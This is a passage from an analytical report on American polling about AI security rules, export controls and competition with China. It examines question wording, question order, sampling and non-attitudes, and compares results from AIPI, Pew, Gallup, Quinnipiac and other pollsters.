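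| June 10–11, 2026 | Keep powerful AI technology from "America's enemies" and maintain "America's strategic advantage" | Same as January 2025 | Export controls, theft by foreign governments | 71% to 17% |
| June 18, 2026 | Protect national security by keeping powerful AI technology from "America's enemies" | Encourage innovation so American companies can develop AI faster | Three bills on chips and chipmaking equipment | 67% to 21% |

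Between January 2025 and June 10–11, 2026, the share of respondents choosing to keep AI from enemies rose 19 points, from 52% to 71%. The margin of error for the difference is about 5.5 points, so chance cannot explain the rise. A reader might conclude that Americans had become much more worried about AI reaching their enemies.

But in June AIPI also added the goal of maintaining "America's strategic advantage" to one option and left the innovation option unchanged. The new wording appeals to people who mainly want the United States to win the AI race, some of whom might have chosen freedom to innovate in January as the better way to stay ahead.

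Support for an option in a forced-choice question can depend heavily on the alternative. In the June 10–11 poll, AIPI twice offered voters a ban on new data centres in their community, described in the same words each time. The ban got 57% when the alternative was data centres with no AI-specific rules, and 38% when the alternative was data centres with guardrails on the AI they ran. A forced-choice result therefore shows preference between the two options offered, not support for either one on its own.

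The added phrase probably does not fully explain the rise to 71%. A week later, the AI Policy Institute (AIPI) left out "strategic advantage" and still found 67%. The two June polls differ by 4 points, which is within the margin of error of about 5.7 points, so there is no sign that removing the phrase reduced support. AIPI's innovation option was less similar to the one in January, but promising faster development and new products does not seem obviously less attractive than promising freedom for developers.

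The question's position in the survey may matter more than its wording. If AIPI numbered the questions in the order people saw them, all three high results came right after questions about China, adversaries or foreign theft. The January question, which had the lowest result, was second in the survey, after one about general feelings towards AI. People who had just read about Chinese companies getting around chip controls would have had a reason to prioritise security that January's respondents did not.

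AIPI's samples also differed, with likely voters in both June polls and general respondents in January and May. Fewer people were unsure in June (12% in each poll, compared with 21% in January), so both options could gain share. But even among people who chose a side, support for the security option rose from 66% to 81% between January 2025 and June 10–11, 2026, so the drop in unsure respondents explains only part of the increase.

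Opinion may also have changed, but the pattern would be odd. If the May survey dates from 2024, support for the security option fell 14 points in under nine months and then rose 19 points over the next year and a half. Support for banning the export of powerful models, which AIPI asked about more consistently, hardly changed between the same May and January polls (64% and 63%). If concern about adversaries had collapsed, that support should have fallen too. The results on priorities are much easier to explain by what AIPI asked and where in the survey the question appeared.

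### What a word like "enemies" adds

Labels can change an answer without adding information about the policy. In another of Schuman and Presser's experiments, interviewers asked whether the United States should send troops if a situation like Vietnam developed elsewhere. Support was about 15 points higher when they added the words "to stop a communist takeover". Most respondents would have known that the war in Vietnam was against communists, so the phrase mainly reminded them why they might want to fight.

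Pollsters on AI use "enemies", "adversaries" and "bad actors" in the same way. Few people would want America's enemies to have powerful AI. A respondent who thinks of China as a competitor or a trading partner might answer differently if the question named China without calling it an enemy. The word "dangerous" in AIPI's May version favors AIPI's side even more, because it presents the models as a threat from the start.

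AIPI's four versions do not isolate the effect of these labels. The lowest and highest results both came from versions that mentioned "America's enemies", so the phrase alone does not guarantee a large majority. No known published split ballot on AI policy changes only the name of the adversary.

ITIF criticised Blue Rose Research for making respondents choose between helping American workers and giving incentives to technology companies, which it called a false choice because new technology can benefit both. The same objection could be made to AIPI's question about whether people prioritised security or innovation more, since someone could want developers to be free to innovate and still want their models protected from theft. AIPI's question is legitimate, but a preference for security does not mean opposition to innovation.

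### When the problem is who answered

Better wording cannot make a poll representative if its respondents chose themselves. The German-language report *CGTN-Umfrage* (2026) describes one such poll, which the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN ran online in July 2026 about American restrictions on Chinese AI. Of the respondents, 90.1% thought the supposed threat from Chinese models had less to do with security than with America's wish to control AI, and 82.1% thought restricting foreign AI companies or open models in the name of national security or intellectual property would harm AI as a whole.

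CGTN, a Chinese state broadcaster, published the poll on its English, Spanish, French, Arabic and Russian platforms, and 4,717 internet users answered within 24 hours. A random sample of that size would have a margin of error of 1.4 points, but that figure doesn't apply here because the respondents were visitors to CGTN's platforms who chose to take part. The report does not give their nationalities or mention any weighting, so the result cannot be compared with polls of Americans.

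AIPI's respondents are volunteers too, but they joined panels that run surveys on many subjects, and AIPI weights them to resemble the electorate. People who answer a CGTN poll have sought out the broadcaster and probably share more of its views than the average person.

A large number of responses does not make a poll's sample representative. In 1936 the magazine *Literary Digest* collected more than two million postal ballots and predicted that Alf Landon would beat President Franklin Roosevelt. Roosevelt won by more than 20 points. The magazine had drawn its mailing list largely from records of telephone and car owners, who were better off than most voters. Roosevelt's opponents were also more likely to return their ballots.

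CGTN's statements were also loaded, but its results suggest that the audience mattered more than the wording. In the July poll, agreement with the reported statements ranged from 82.1% to 90.1%. In March, CGTN (2026) polled 8,723 people in the same five languages about international cooperation in technology, and reported agreement of 84.9% and 90.4%. Respondents who approve of every statement at nearly the same high rate are probably not weighing each one.

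## Do people hold these opinions, or form them while answering?

Most Americans probably have no opinion on AI security requirements or export licences until a pollster asks. Many do have older views about technology companies, government and China that they can apply to a new proposal. There is fairly good evidence that people answer questions about AI rules this way, but little evidence that their older views determine their answers on details, such as whether to ban sales of every AI chip or only the best ones.

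### What respondents know before the question

When AIPI asked about open release in 2023, it avoided the term "model weights" because it expected most people not to know it. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) report a December 2025 survey that tested people's knowledge of AI. It covered 14,239 adults in seven countries, including 2,012 Americans, and ended with three multiple-choice questions. One asked which of Anthropic, the shipping firm Maersk, the mining firm Rio Tinto and the insurer Allianz was known for developing AI. The others asked people to pick out an AI application (face recognition) and a feared consequence of AI (convincing fake videos). About 23% got all three right.

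Americans may have done better than the seven countries together, and Anthropic has been in the news much more since then. But someone who can't pick Anthropic out of that list is unlikely to have a view on how the company should store its model weights.

*Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (Program for Public Consultation, 2025) found that 30% of adults said they had read or heard "a lot" about recent developments in AI, while 31% said they had heard a little or nothing. The question was about AI in general, so people who had heard a lot may still have heard nothing about export licences.

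Some respondents admit they have no view. Between 17% and 24% chose "not sure" when AIPI asked about security requirements, bans on exporting models and the three chip bills, and 30% did so on Chinese access to cloud computing. When Verasight offered a neutral answer on restricting China's access to technology, 44% chose it. Non-attitudes, which are answers made up on the spot by people with no prior opinion, are harder to detect because they look like any other answer in the overall results.

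### Converse's panel, and a law that never existed

The political scientist Philip Converse raised this problem in a 1964 essay, *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics*. Researchers at the University of Michigan had asked the same Americans the same policy questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. From one interview to the next, only about thirteen people in twenty took the same side, compared with the ten in twenty expected if everyone had answered by tossing a coin.

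Some of these people could have changed their minds, so Converse compared answers given two years apart with answers given four years apart. If opinions had drifted, the answers four years apart should have matched less closely. On a question about leaving housing and electric power to private business, they matched about equally well. Converse concluded that a small group held firm views throughout, while a much larger group answered more or less at random every time. He later estimated that fewer than one person in five had a real opinion on that question.

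AIPI interviews a new sample for each poll, so its results can't show whether someone who supported a security requirement in January would still support it in June. Stable totals aren't evidence that individuals kept their opinions either, because a large group answering by coin toss would also produce about the same totals each time.

The totals limit how many people can have answered at random. In June 2026, 70% of AIPI's respondents supported a security requirement and 14% opposed it. People who answer at random split evenly between the two sides, so at most 14% of the sample can have supported the requirement by chance. The other 56% must have leaned towards it for some reason.

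People may have very little reason for the answers they give in a survey. In a study published in 1980, George Bishop and colleagues at the University of Cincinnati asked local residents whether the government should repeal the Public Affairs Act of 1975. No such law existed, but about a third of respondents took a position on it. When interviewers first asked whether people had an opinion, about one in ten or fewer offered one. The Washington Post asked a national sample about the same fictitious law in 1995, and 43% took a side.

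### Old values, new policy

Schuman and Presser ran similar experiments with real but obscure bills, and thought that few respondents answered at random. They thought people guess what a bill is about from its name, often wrongly, and then give a reasonable opinion on what they imagine. Someone who hears "Public Affairs Act" may picture government interference and say whether they dislike it. That answer reveals something about the person but is worthless as evidence about the law. In the Washington Post's experiment, some respondents heard that President Clinton wanted to repeal the act and others that Republicans in Congress did, and many people sided with their own party.

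Other political scientists have disputed Converse's view in two ways. Christopher Achen argued in 1975 that vague survey questions caused much of the instability that Converse had blamed on the public. Stanley Feldman argued in 1988 that people can have real opinions on policy without a worked-out ideology, by deriving them from a few core beliefs, such as support for equal opportunity or free enterprise.

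This defence suits questions about AI security quite well. To support a law against the theft of AI models, a respondent needs to think it would be bad for a foreign government to steal powerful technology, and that companies should pay to prevent it. Neither belief requires knowledge of model weights. The 70% can therefore reflect a real opinion about the aim of a security requirement while giving almost no information about how strict respondents think the rule should be.

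AIPI's similar results for three quite different chip bills fit both Converse's account and his critics', but the two accounts make different predictions about other things. If people are applying values, they should still support a policy after hearing a serious argument against it, and their support should depend on what else they believe.

### Hearing ten arguments before deciding

The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation tries to get respondents to think before they answer. In its 2025 survey, which took about 20 minutes, respondents read a briefing on AI and a description of a proposal, then rated arguments for and against it as convincing or unconvincing. They then scored the proposal from 0 to 10 and finally said whether they favoured it. According to its report, *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence*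 (2025), experts from each side of the debate checked the text for accuracy and balance. The programme also removed people who rushed through the survey or gave the same answer to question after question.

The proposal nearest to a security requirement would make AI programs pass a test before anyone could use them for important decisions, such as who gets a loan, a job or medical coverage. The government or an approved outside body would test for compliance with regulations, adherence to professional best practice, freedom from unintended bias, and "security protections for data privacy and against hacking". These protections concern hackers who might break into a bank's or insurer's system, and respondents read nothing about foreign governments copying a model.

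| Argument for testing | Convincing (very convincing) | Argument against testing | Convincing (very convincing) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government should prevent mass harm, as it does with new drugs | 83% (39%) | Government should wait for clear evidence of a problem | 60% (20%) |
| Companies cut corners to beat competitors | 84% (40%) | Industry can test faster than government | 64% (22%) |
| AI errors have already cost people wages and homes | 84% (47%) | Existing law already makes companies liable | 62% (20%) |
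| Companies use AI to harm customers for profit | 82% (45%) | Companies that harm customers lose business | 59% (19%) |
| Many AI programs are biased against some groups | 77% (33%) | Officials could build their own bias into the tests | 69% (25%) |

After all this, 79% favoured the proposal and 20% opposed it. The programme had found 81% support in March 2024.

Each argument for and against testing convinced a majority of respondents. The claim that companies cut corners convinced 84%, and the claim that officials would bias the tests convinced 69%, so at least 53% must have found both convincing. Some of these people may agree with whatever they read, but that would raise the figures for both sides equally, so it can't explain why the average argument for testing convinced 82% and the average argument against it 63%.

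The scores out of 10 suggest that some of the support was lukewarm. Only 70% rated the proposal above 5, the point labelled "just tolerable", so at least 9% of the sample favoured a policy they had rated as tolerable at best. The programme seems to have offered no "don't know" answer, which may have pushed undecided people to choose a side.

The survey can't show how far the arguments moved people, because nobody voted before reading them. Support was high after people had read arguments on both sides, but that result is consistent with the arguments having lowered support by 10 points, raised it by 10 points or had no effect. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) did compare views before and after. In that experiment, 746 people divided a budget between AI safety priorities. Their views shifted significantly, most of all when they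 took part in a discussion with AI agents themselves. The priorities did not concern theft or exports, but the experiment suggests that discussion can change people's preferences on AI policy.

The Maryland results also give some evidence that majority support for testing doesn't come from ignorance. Support was 93% among people with postgraduate degrees and 75% among those with a high-school education or less. If most supporters were agreeing without understanding the subject, one would expect support to be at least as high in the less educated group.

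Another part of the survey tested a security argument against requiring companies to tell the government, on request, how they had trained an AI program. Opponents argued that the government "is known to have many data breaches" and that a leak could compromise intellectual property. Although 59% found this convincing, 74% still favoured the rule. People seem willing to accept some risk of leaks in exchange for oversight, at least when the argument doesn't mention China.

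### Choosing between policies built at random

A conjoint experiment tests opinions without asking about them directly. Each respondent compares two invented policies, whose features a computer has chosen at random, and picks one. After thousands of choices, researchers compare how often people picked policies with and without a given feature. Because the other features were also random, the difference measures that feature's effect on people's choices.

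Lundgren and Tallberg varied three features of the proposals: whether they aimed to strengthen people's safety or technological innovation, whether government authorities or technology firms would write the rules, and whether the rules would be national or international. Each person judged nine pairs of proposals, three each on AI in the workplace, policing and warfare. Before each set of three, they read a short account of the benefits and risks.

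| Feature | Change in how often Americans chose a proposal | Estimated split when the two proposals differed on it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety instead of innovation | +16.8 points | 65 to 35 |
| Government instead of technology firms | +2.8 points | 52 to 48 |
| International instead of national rules | +0.4 points, within chance | 50 to 50 |

The last column accounts for the fact that in about 43% of pairs, the two proposals had the same aim, so the aim couldn't affect the choice. The whole 16.8-point effect must come from the other 57%, where the safety proposal led by 16.8 ÷ 0.57 ≈ 29 points, or roughly 65 to 35.

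This is a smaller majority than the 80% to 19% that Fox News found for protecting the public interest over promoting innovation. The conjoint probably gives a better idea of how much safety matters to people when they have other things to consider. It also described innovation as a purpose of regulation, not as something regulation would hold back.

Americans only slightly preferred rules written by government to rules written by companies, and the purpose of the rules mattered much more than who wrote them. Lundgren and Tallberg's estimates imply that Americans would choose a safety rule written by technology firms in about 57% of comparisons and an innovation rule written by government in about 43%. The slight preference for government fits the Gallup result in which almost equal shares wanted the government and the companies to make the rules.

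Lundgren and Tallberg also shuffled the order of the three subjects in the experiment and checked whether preferences changed as the survey went on. In results that combine all seven countries, the preference for safety over innovation stayed about the same. Their estimates imply that the preference for government over companies grew from about half a point in the first set of comparisons to between 3 and 5 points in the later ones. Many respondents apparently arrived with a view on safety but worked out who should be in charge while answering.

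Respondents also chose the first proposal 55.8% of the time, though the order carried no information. This would happen if about 12% of choices went to the first proposal regardless of its content and the rest split evenly. Random assignment keeps this tendency from distorting the comparisons between features, but the same tendency could bias an ordinary poll that always lists its options in the same order.

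The preference for safety does not seem to come from careless answers. An attention check hidden at the end of a long question told respondents to tick only "Radio" and "TikTok", and 43% of the Americans failed it. When Lundgren and Tallberg removed everyone who failed from the samples in all seven countries, the preferences became slightly stronger.

They also looked at who wanted AI regulated at all. After controlling for age, education, income and other characteristics, people who had answered all three knowledge questions correctly scored 0.26 points higher on a seven-point scale of support for regulation. People who saw AI as a risk scored 0.63 points higher than those who saw it as an opportunity. We would expect these patterns if people were applying beliefs they already held.

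Trust in technology firms, however, had no significant link with support for regulation, and neither did trust in government or left-right ideology. Trust mattered more to opinions on who should write the rules, with those who had little trust in technology firms leaning more towards government.

None of the three features was a security requirement or an export control. "Safety" meant protecting people from harm by AI used at work, by the police or in war, so the 65 to 35 split is only indirect evidence of views on theft or sales to China.

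### The same questions in other words

Another way to test an opinion is to ask about it again in different words. The research organisation Rethink Priorities (2023) did this in April 2023 with 2,444 American adults, repeating questions from YouGov and Monmouth University to see whether their results would hold under a different framing. It called its results preliminary and said researchers still had significant work to do to be sure of eliciting "meaningful attitudes, rather than pseudo-opinions".

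YouGov asked three versions of a question about an open letter calling for a pause on some AI research, and found 58% to 61% support and 19% to 23% opposition. One version said that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed the letter. Rethink Priorities later asked a version saying that "some" technology leaders had signed it and others disagreed. It found 51% support and 25% opposition, with 20% neutral and 4% who didn't know. The more neutral wording may have reduced support by 7 to 10 points, but supporters still outnumbered opponents two to one.

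The results differed more on the question that Rethink Priorities changed least. Monmouth asked whether a federal agency should regulate AI the way the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines, and found 55% in favour and 41% against. With very similar wording, Rethink Priorities found 70% in favour and 21% against. The samples probably explain part of this gap. Rethink Priorities recruited through Prolific, a website where people take studies for pay, and adjusted the results to match the population. Monmouth also did its interviews in January, before the open letter.

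People's overall views of AI varied more between the two polls than their views on policy did. In Monmouth's poll, 9% expected AI to do more good than harm and 41% expected the reverse. In Rethink Priorities' poll, 48% expected more good and 31% more harm. Rethink Priorities offered more options between the extremes, and it suggested that Monmouth's description of AI as "computers that can think for themselves" might have made respondents think of hostile machines. Respondents who expected good things from AI were more likely to oppose the pause and the regulator, but majorities in both polls supported a regulator.

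Rethink Priorities compared separate polls and did not assign wordings at random, so it can't tell how much of any gap came from the wording. Its results do suggest that support for restraining AI is broad but not intense, since 72% said they worried little or not at all about AI's negative effects in their daily lives.

### Does fear of China settle the question?

If people judge export controls by their feelings about China, their opinions of the controls may be only as stable as those feelings, which have changed quickly. Bulman (2022), in *Instinctive Commercial Peace Theorists?*, cites Gallup polls in which the share of Americans naming China as their country's greatest enemy rose from 11% in 2018 to 45% in 2021. He attributes part of the change to the first Trump administration, which began to describe trade with China as a matter of security.

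It is also unclear which trade policy makes sense for someone who fears China. A person who expects a conflict might want less trade, to avoid strengthening an enemy, or more trade, to give both countries a reason to keep the peace. Political scientists call the belief that trade prevents war the "commercial peace".

Bulman tested this with an experiment on 1,015 Americans recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. A randomly chosen group read a short text saying that academic studies had consistently found that countries that trade more are less likely to go to war, and the rest read nothing. The text reduced support for the tariffs on Chinese goods, except among people who were already worried about security, apparently because they had already reached the same conclusion. In the same survey, people who worried about war with China were more likely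 to say that they had turned against the tariffs since 2018.

The experiment used Mechanical Turk workers, who don't represent the country. The text they read gave only one side, and its appeal to academic studies may explain some of the effect. The people who said they had turned against the tariffs were also recalling views from almost four years earlier.

People may think about chips differently from ordinary goods. A tariff raises the price of Chinese products in the United States, while an export control keeps American technology out of China. In a 2017 study that Bulman describes, Allison Carnegie and Nikhar Gaikwad tested a case closer to chips. They found that people avoid trade with an adversary when they learn that it would strengthen the adversary's military, but that believing trade promotes peace could overcome this reluctance. Together, the two studies may help explain why American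 Compass's respondents wanted both a ban on chip sales and closer economic cooperation with Beijing. They may have seen chip sales as a danger and other trade as a way to promote peace.

Information can move opinion in an unexpected direction. In *Can Evidence-Based Information Shift Preferences Towards Trade Policy?*, Alfaro, Chen and Chor (2023) surveyed more than 18,000 Americans between 2018 and 2022 and gave randomly chosen groups short summaries of research on trade with China. People who read that Chinese imports had eliminated manufacturing jobs became more supportive of limiting imports, but so did people who read that those imports had lowered prices, or that American tariffs had raised them. Respondents seem to have reacted more to the subject of trade with China, which already concerned them, than to the findings they read. These experiments were about jobs and prices, so they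 don't show how people would respond to a security argument.

Alfaro and colleagues also found that support for a restriction depends heavily on whether people must choose it over other policies. When asked a yes-or-no question, 57% to 62% wanted more limits on imports. When the same people picked their three favourite policies from a list of eight, which included better education and a higher minimum wage, only 23% to 28% chose import limits. Americans who support a chip ban when asked about it alone might well rank it low on a similar list.

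### The experiment that would test these policies directly

None of these experiments varied a security requirement or a control on AI exports, and AIPI's toplines don't report results separately for each group in its split-sample experiments. Lundgren and Tallberg write that most earlier studies measured general attitudes to AI's risks and benefits, with little on concrete choices about regulation. That makes a published experiment on either policy less likely, though one may exist.

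Their method would suit both subjects. Researchers could randomly vary whether a law required developers to protect their models from theft, how much it cost, which countries it shut out, and whether it covered chips, rented computing power or published models. The results would show whether people who support "restrictions" care which ones they get. To find out whether the preferences last, researchers would also have to ask the same people again a year or two later, as Converse's colleagues did.

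## What happens when security is set against speed and the race with China?

Most Americans want the United States to lead the world in AI, and most also want safety rules that would slow American companies down. When pollsters make them choose between rules and speed, they choose rules by as much as nine to one. The majority for rules is smaller, and sometimes disappears, when the pollster adds that slowing down could mean falling behind China.

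### How China became an argument for opposite policies

A country can protect a lead by holding back its rival or by moving faster itself. Export controls deny the rival chips and models, and security requirements stop it from catching up by copying American technology. Subsidies and lighter regulation are meant to make American companies faster. People who worry about China can therefore argue for either more rules or fewer.

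American leaders have argued for both security and speed. According to Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), Joe Biden emphasised keeping AI away from adversaries such as China, which might use it for cyberattacks or military purposes, while Donald Trump has declared that the United States "must have the most powerful AI systems in the world". The Program for Public Consultation notes that the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 opposes government regulation on the grounds that it would keep the country from dominating AI. Swartz's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety* (2026) lists Senator Ted Cruz and David Sacks, formerly the White House's "AI czar", among those who say that regulation could hand the lead to China. But the Trump administration also wrote the November 2026 rule on chips in foreign data centres.

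A security requirement could help or hurt the United States in the race with China, because it slows American companies a little but also protects what they have built. Suppose American developers are 12 months ahead of China's, and a security rule would slow them by one month a year. The rule would shrink the lead to 11 months, but a theft without it could erase the lead entirely. If the rule would prevent the theft, it leaves a larger lead on average whenever the chance of a theft that year is above one in twelve, or about 8%. If a theft closed only half the gap, because the thief would still lack the developer's staff, methods and chips, the threshold would be one in six.

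Nobody knows how much security measures would delay AI development, and no known published poll has given respondents an estimate. So people who say they would accept slower development for the sake of security are not agreeing to a particular delay.

### Two routes to the same lead

AIPI asked about the two routes directly in its January 2025 poll of 1,228 people. It described them as interventions that "could help the US retain a lead over China on AI" and asked which type respondents most preferred. The AI Policy Institute reports these results:

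| Option | Share |
|---|---|
| "Export controls and security requirements to restrict China's ability to develop powerful AI quickly" | 45% |
| "Subsidies and limiting regulation to increase America's ability to develop powerful AI quickly" | 25% |
| Not sure | 30% |

The 20-point gap is far larger than the roughly 6 points that chance could produce in this poll. Among people who took a side, 64% chose restrictions, but less than half of the whole sample did. Support was much higher earlier in the survey, when AIPI asked about restrictions alone, with 64% siding with supporters of cybersecurity requirements and 63% wanting to ban exports of powerful models.

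At least 19% of respondents (64% − 45%) must have sided with the supporters of cybersecurity requirements and then not chosen the option that included them. They may still have supported the requirements. Both options now promised a lead over China, so concern about China no longer favored either one.

Each option also combined two policies, so respondents could not choose export controls without security requirements, or subsidies with strict regulation. Washington has combined parts of the two options before. In 2022 Congress approved subsidies for American chip factories, and about two months later the Commerce Department restricted chip sales to China. AIPI did not offer that combination, which may be one reason 30% of respondents were not sure.

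The 25% who chose the second option is much larger than the 7% who chose no regulation when AIPI asked the same people to choose between safety mandates and no regulation. The mention of China, the subsidies and the softer phrase "limiting regulation" could each explain part of the difference.

The Cicero Institute's *2025 National AI Poll* (2025) shows a similar difference. The institute is a think tank whose founder, Joe Lonsdale, also co-founded the defence software company Palantir. In general, 57% of voters wanted more regulation of AI, 15% wanted no change and 7% wanted less. But 34% wanted it to be easier for companies to develop AI "that helps improve national security", 23% wanted no change, and the other 43% wanted it to be more difficult or had no opinion. Mentioning national security seems to make many more people willing to help AI companies, though not a majority.

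### How much does American leadership matter to people?

Estimates of how many Americans think leadership in AI is important range from just under half to nearly four in five. Much of the difference comes from which answers a pollster counts as "important".

Pew asked 3,488 adults on June 22–28, 2026 how important it was for the United States to be the world's leader in developing AI. According to Pew Research Center's *Topline questionnaire* (2026), 22% said extremely important, 21% very, 34% somewhat, 13% not too and 9% not at all. Pew reported the top two answers together, as 43%. Including "somewhat" would have raised the figure to 77%.

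RAND, a research organisation that does much of its work for the US government, had asked a similar question in spring 2025. It had 2,000 people rate the importance of American leadership from 0 (unimportant) to 10 (critical to the national interest). Of these, 37% gave a 10 and 72% gave at least a 6. The average works out at about 7.3. Concern about China becoming the leader was almost identical, with 38% giving a 10 and 72% at least a 6.

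RAND asked whether Americans share the administration's view of AI as a contest that the country must win, and concluded that the answer was "a resounding yes". That is a strong reading of a question that didn't ask people to give anything up for AI leadership. A person can rate leadership 10 out of 10 and give safety, jobs and clean air the same score.

RAND found that people who were more familiar with AI rated American leadership as more important, even after allowing for sex, education and age. Familiarity made no real difference to concern about a Chinese lead. RAND infers that many people value American leadership because they see AI as an opportunity, but worry about a Chinese lead because of their view of China in general. If so, arguments about American success and arguments about the Chinese threat may persuade different people.

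In a 2025 survey, Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project also found that 79% of respondents thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries (Vigers and Lall, *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*). The project is a nonprofit that Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, founded to strengthen America's technological position.

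Unlike the others, American Compass' May 2026 survey of 1,000 registered voters let respondents say that "AI is not a 'race,' everyone benefits from technological progress", and a quarter did so. The chart in *Disfavored Nation* (American Compass, 2026) shows that 32% called winning the race very important and 18% somewhat important, for a total of 50%, while 10% called it not important and 15% were not sure. The summary at the top of the publication puts that total at 54%, which matches neither the chart nor the text below the summary.

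The option to reject the idea of a race probably explains most of the gap between American Compass and the others. Among the 60% of respondents who accepted that there was a race and had a view on it, about 83% (50 ÷ 60) thought that winning was at least somewhat important, which is close to Pew's 77% and Gallup's 79%. When a pollster only asks how important it is to lead, people who reject the idea of a race still have to rate the importance of leading, and some of them probably choose "somewhat".

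American Compass's extra option includes an argument (everyone benefits from progress) that the other answers lack, so it isn't neutral. Choosing it is also weak evidence of someone's views on export controls, since a person could believe that AI is not a race and still not want China to have American chips.

Two polls from autumn 2026 asked about competing with China, which may sound less appealing than leading the world. In September, the Quinnipiac University Poll found that 69% called competing with China important. In October, AP-NORC found that slightly under half of adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to do this, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*. Quinnipiac's 69% may include people who answered "somewhat important", as does the 91% it reported for wanting the country to establish guardrails for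 AI. If so, the two results are compatible, since including "somewhat" added 34 points to Pew's figure.

| Poll | What respondents rated | Strongest answers | Including milder answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, spring 2025 | US as world leader in AI, from 0 to 10 | 37% gave a 10 | 72% gave at least a 6 |
| Vigers and Lall, Gallup, 2025 | US having more advanced AI than other countries | Not given | 79% |
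| American Compass, May 2026 | Winning the AI race | 32% very important | 50% at least somewhat |
| Pew Research Center, June 2026 | US as world leader in developing AI | 43% extremely or very important | 77% at least somewhat |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Competing with China | Not given | 69% |
| Los Angeles Times, AP-NORC, October 2026 | Competing with China, as a government priority | Slightly under half, extremely or very important | Not given |

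AP-NORC also asked about other government priorities for AI. About eight in ten adults rated keeping AI under human control as highly important, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. Most also gave high importance to limiting environmental harm and growing the economy, and about half did so for innovation. Competing with China ranked last of the six priorities in the Associated Press story. Respondents could rate every priority as highly important, so the ranking shows what they care about most but not what they would give up.

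In a March 2026 survey for the Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of creative organisations, guardrails and copyright protection similarly had more support than the view that it is important for America to lead China in technology (Jones, 2026, *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds*). The campaign represents actors, musicians and writers whose work AI threatens, so it had a strong interest in that result. Here too, respondents seem to have rated the ideas separately, without having to give up one for another.

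### Rules against speed

Gallup asked whether the government should "maintain rules" on safety and data security even if that slowed progress in AI, or develop AI as quickly as possible even if that meant reducing the rules. Eighty percent chose the rules, 9% chose speed and 11% were unsure. Vigers and Lall point out that Gallup did not ask which rules people wanted to keep.

The word "maintain" probably raised support for the rules a little, since people tend to dislike losing a protection they think they have, even though there was hardly any federal law on the safety of advanced AI in 2025. Mentioning data security may also have drawn support from people who mainly worry about their personal information. But Gallup's partner exists to promote American competitiveness, so it had little reason to favour the most popular answer.

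At least 59% of the sample (80% + 79% − 100%) must have wanted both the rules and the most advanced AI. Many of them probably saw no conflict, because Gallup mentioned slower development but not that another country might overtake America as a result.

In Quinnipiac's September 2026 poll, 86% supported independent safety standards even if they meant slower development. When the poll offered four views on how AI companies in the United States should handle the pace of development, 47% wanted them to slow down and 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems "until their safety can be evaluated". That same month, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also reported more support for slowing down than for stopping.

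Quinnipiac's options concerned only American companies, so Chinese developers could carry on if those companies stopped. Some respondents may have considered this and accepted it, while others may have imagined the whole industry slowing down.

Nearly two thirds of Americans think AI is moving too fast. In Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), based on a February survey, 63% said too quickly, 19% said about the right pace, 2% said too slowly and 16% were unsure. AP-NORC's October figures were 64% too fast, 27% about right and 8% too slow. Most people who think AI is moving too fast probably see slower development as a benefit, but Gallup and Quinnipiac both presented it as something to accept in exchange for safety. The large majorities in those two polls may therefore be weak evidence of what people would sacrifice.

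### When the price is the lead itself

Falling behind China is a more serious drawback than slower AI development, because even people who want AI to slow down may not want to fall behind. Pollsters have asked people to weigh security against competition with China in several ways.

Fox News surveyed 1,001 registered voters on December 12–15, 2025, most of them by telephone, with a margin of error of 3 points (Fox News, 2025). Eight in ten favoured a careful approach to developing AI, to manage potential risks to the country, and two in ten preferred to advance rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China (Balara, 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development*). The question gave a benefit for each option but no drawbacks, so respondents could choose caution without saying they would let China get ahead, and few people object to being careful.

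An earlier AIPI poll, in June 2024, asked people to choose between safety restrictions and outpacing China. TIME reported that 50% preferred the restrictions and 23% preferred to race, a lead of 27 points, compared with about 60 in the Fox News poll. About a quarter of AIPI's respondents took neither side, while 1% or fewer answered "don't know" to most questions in the Fox News poll, probably because Fox recorded that answer only when someone volunteered it. The undecided explain only part of the difference, since restrictions led by 68% to 32% among AIPI respondents who took a side, still a narrower margin than in the Fox News poll.

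Change Research, a polling firm that works mostly for Democratic and progressive clients, surveyed 2,702 registered voters on April 3–7, 2026. A majority preferred stricter rules even if that meant potentially ceding the lead in AI to China. A majority also preferred stricter rules in the firm's March 23–28, 2025 survey of 2,299 registered voters, which described a milder downside, that American companies would become less competitive globally.

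Swartz, the firm's head of product, gives no percentages for either result, and readers have to sign up for a data portal to see them. A "majority" could mean 51% or 75%. The difference matters because the April question is one of the few that made people consider losing the lead.

In the 2025 survey, Change Research also found majority support for maintaining America's lead and for slowing China's AI development. Swartz concludes that voters want both safety and an advantage over China, but put safety first when they have to choose. This may be why export controls are much easier to support than deregulation. Controls on chips and models slow China without removing any protection at home, so voters who want both can back them along with stricter safety rules.

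In Quinnipiac's September poll, 81% similarly put safety first and 69% still considered competing with China important, so at least half of the sample held both views. The university interviewed 1,202 adults on September 24–27, with a margin of error of 3.5 points, according to *Poll Finds Most Americans Concerned About AI's Potential Threat to Humanity*, an agency-based report on Al-Ahed News, a Lebanese site linked to Hezbollah.

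A Politico poll published about a week earlier found no such majority. In it, 63% of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but they were "split on whether it's acceptable to slow down and potentially fall behind" to reduce that risk. Goddard (2026), in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*, quotes this from Politico's report, which adds that Trump's voters in particular wanted to keep the lead.

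| Poll | What caution would cost, as the pollster put it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| TIME, AIPI, June 2024 | Not racing to outpace China | 50% for safety restrictions, 23% for racing |
| Swartz, Change Research, March 2025 | American companies become less competitive globally | Majority for stricter rules |
| Vigers and Lall, Gallup, 2025 | Slower development | 80% for rules, 9% for speed |
| Balara, Fox News, December 2025 | No cost stated | About 80% for care, 20% for speed |
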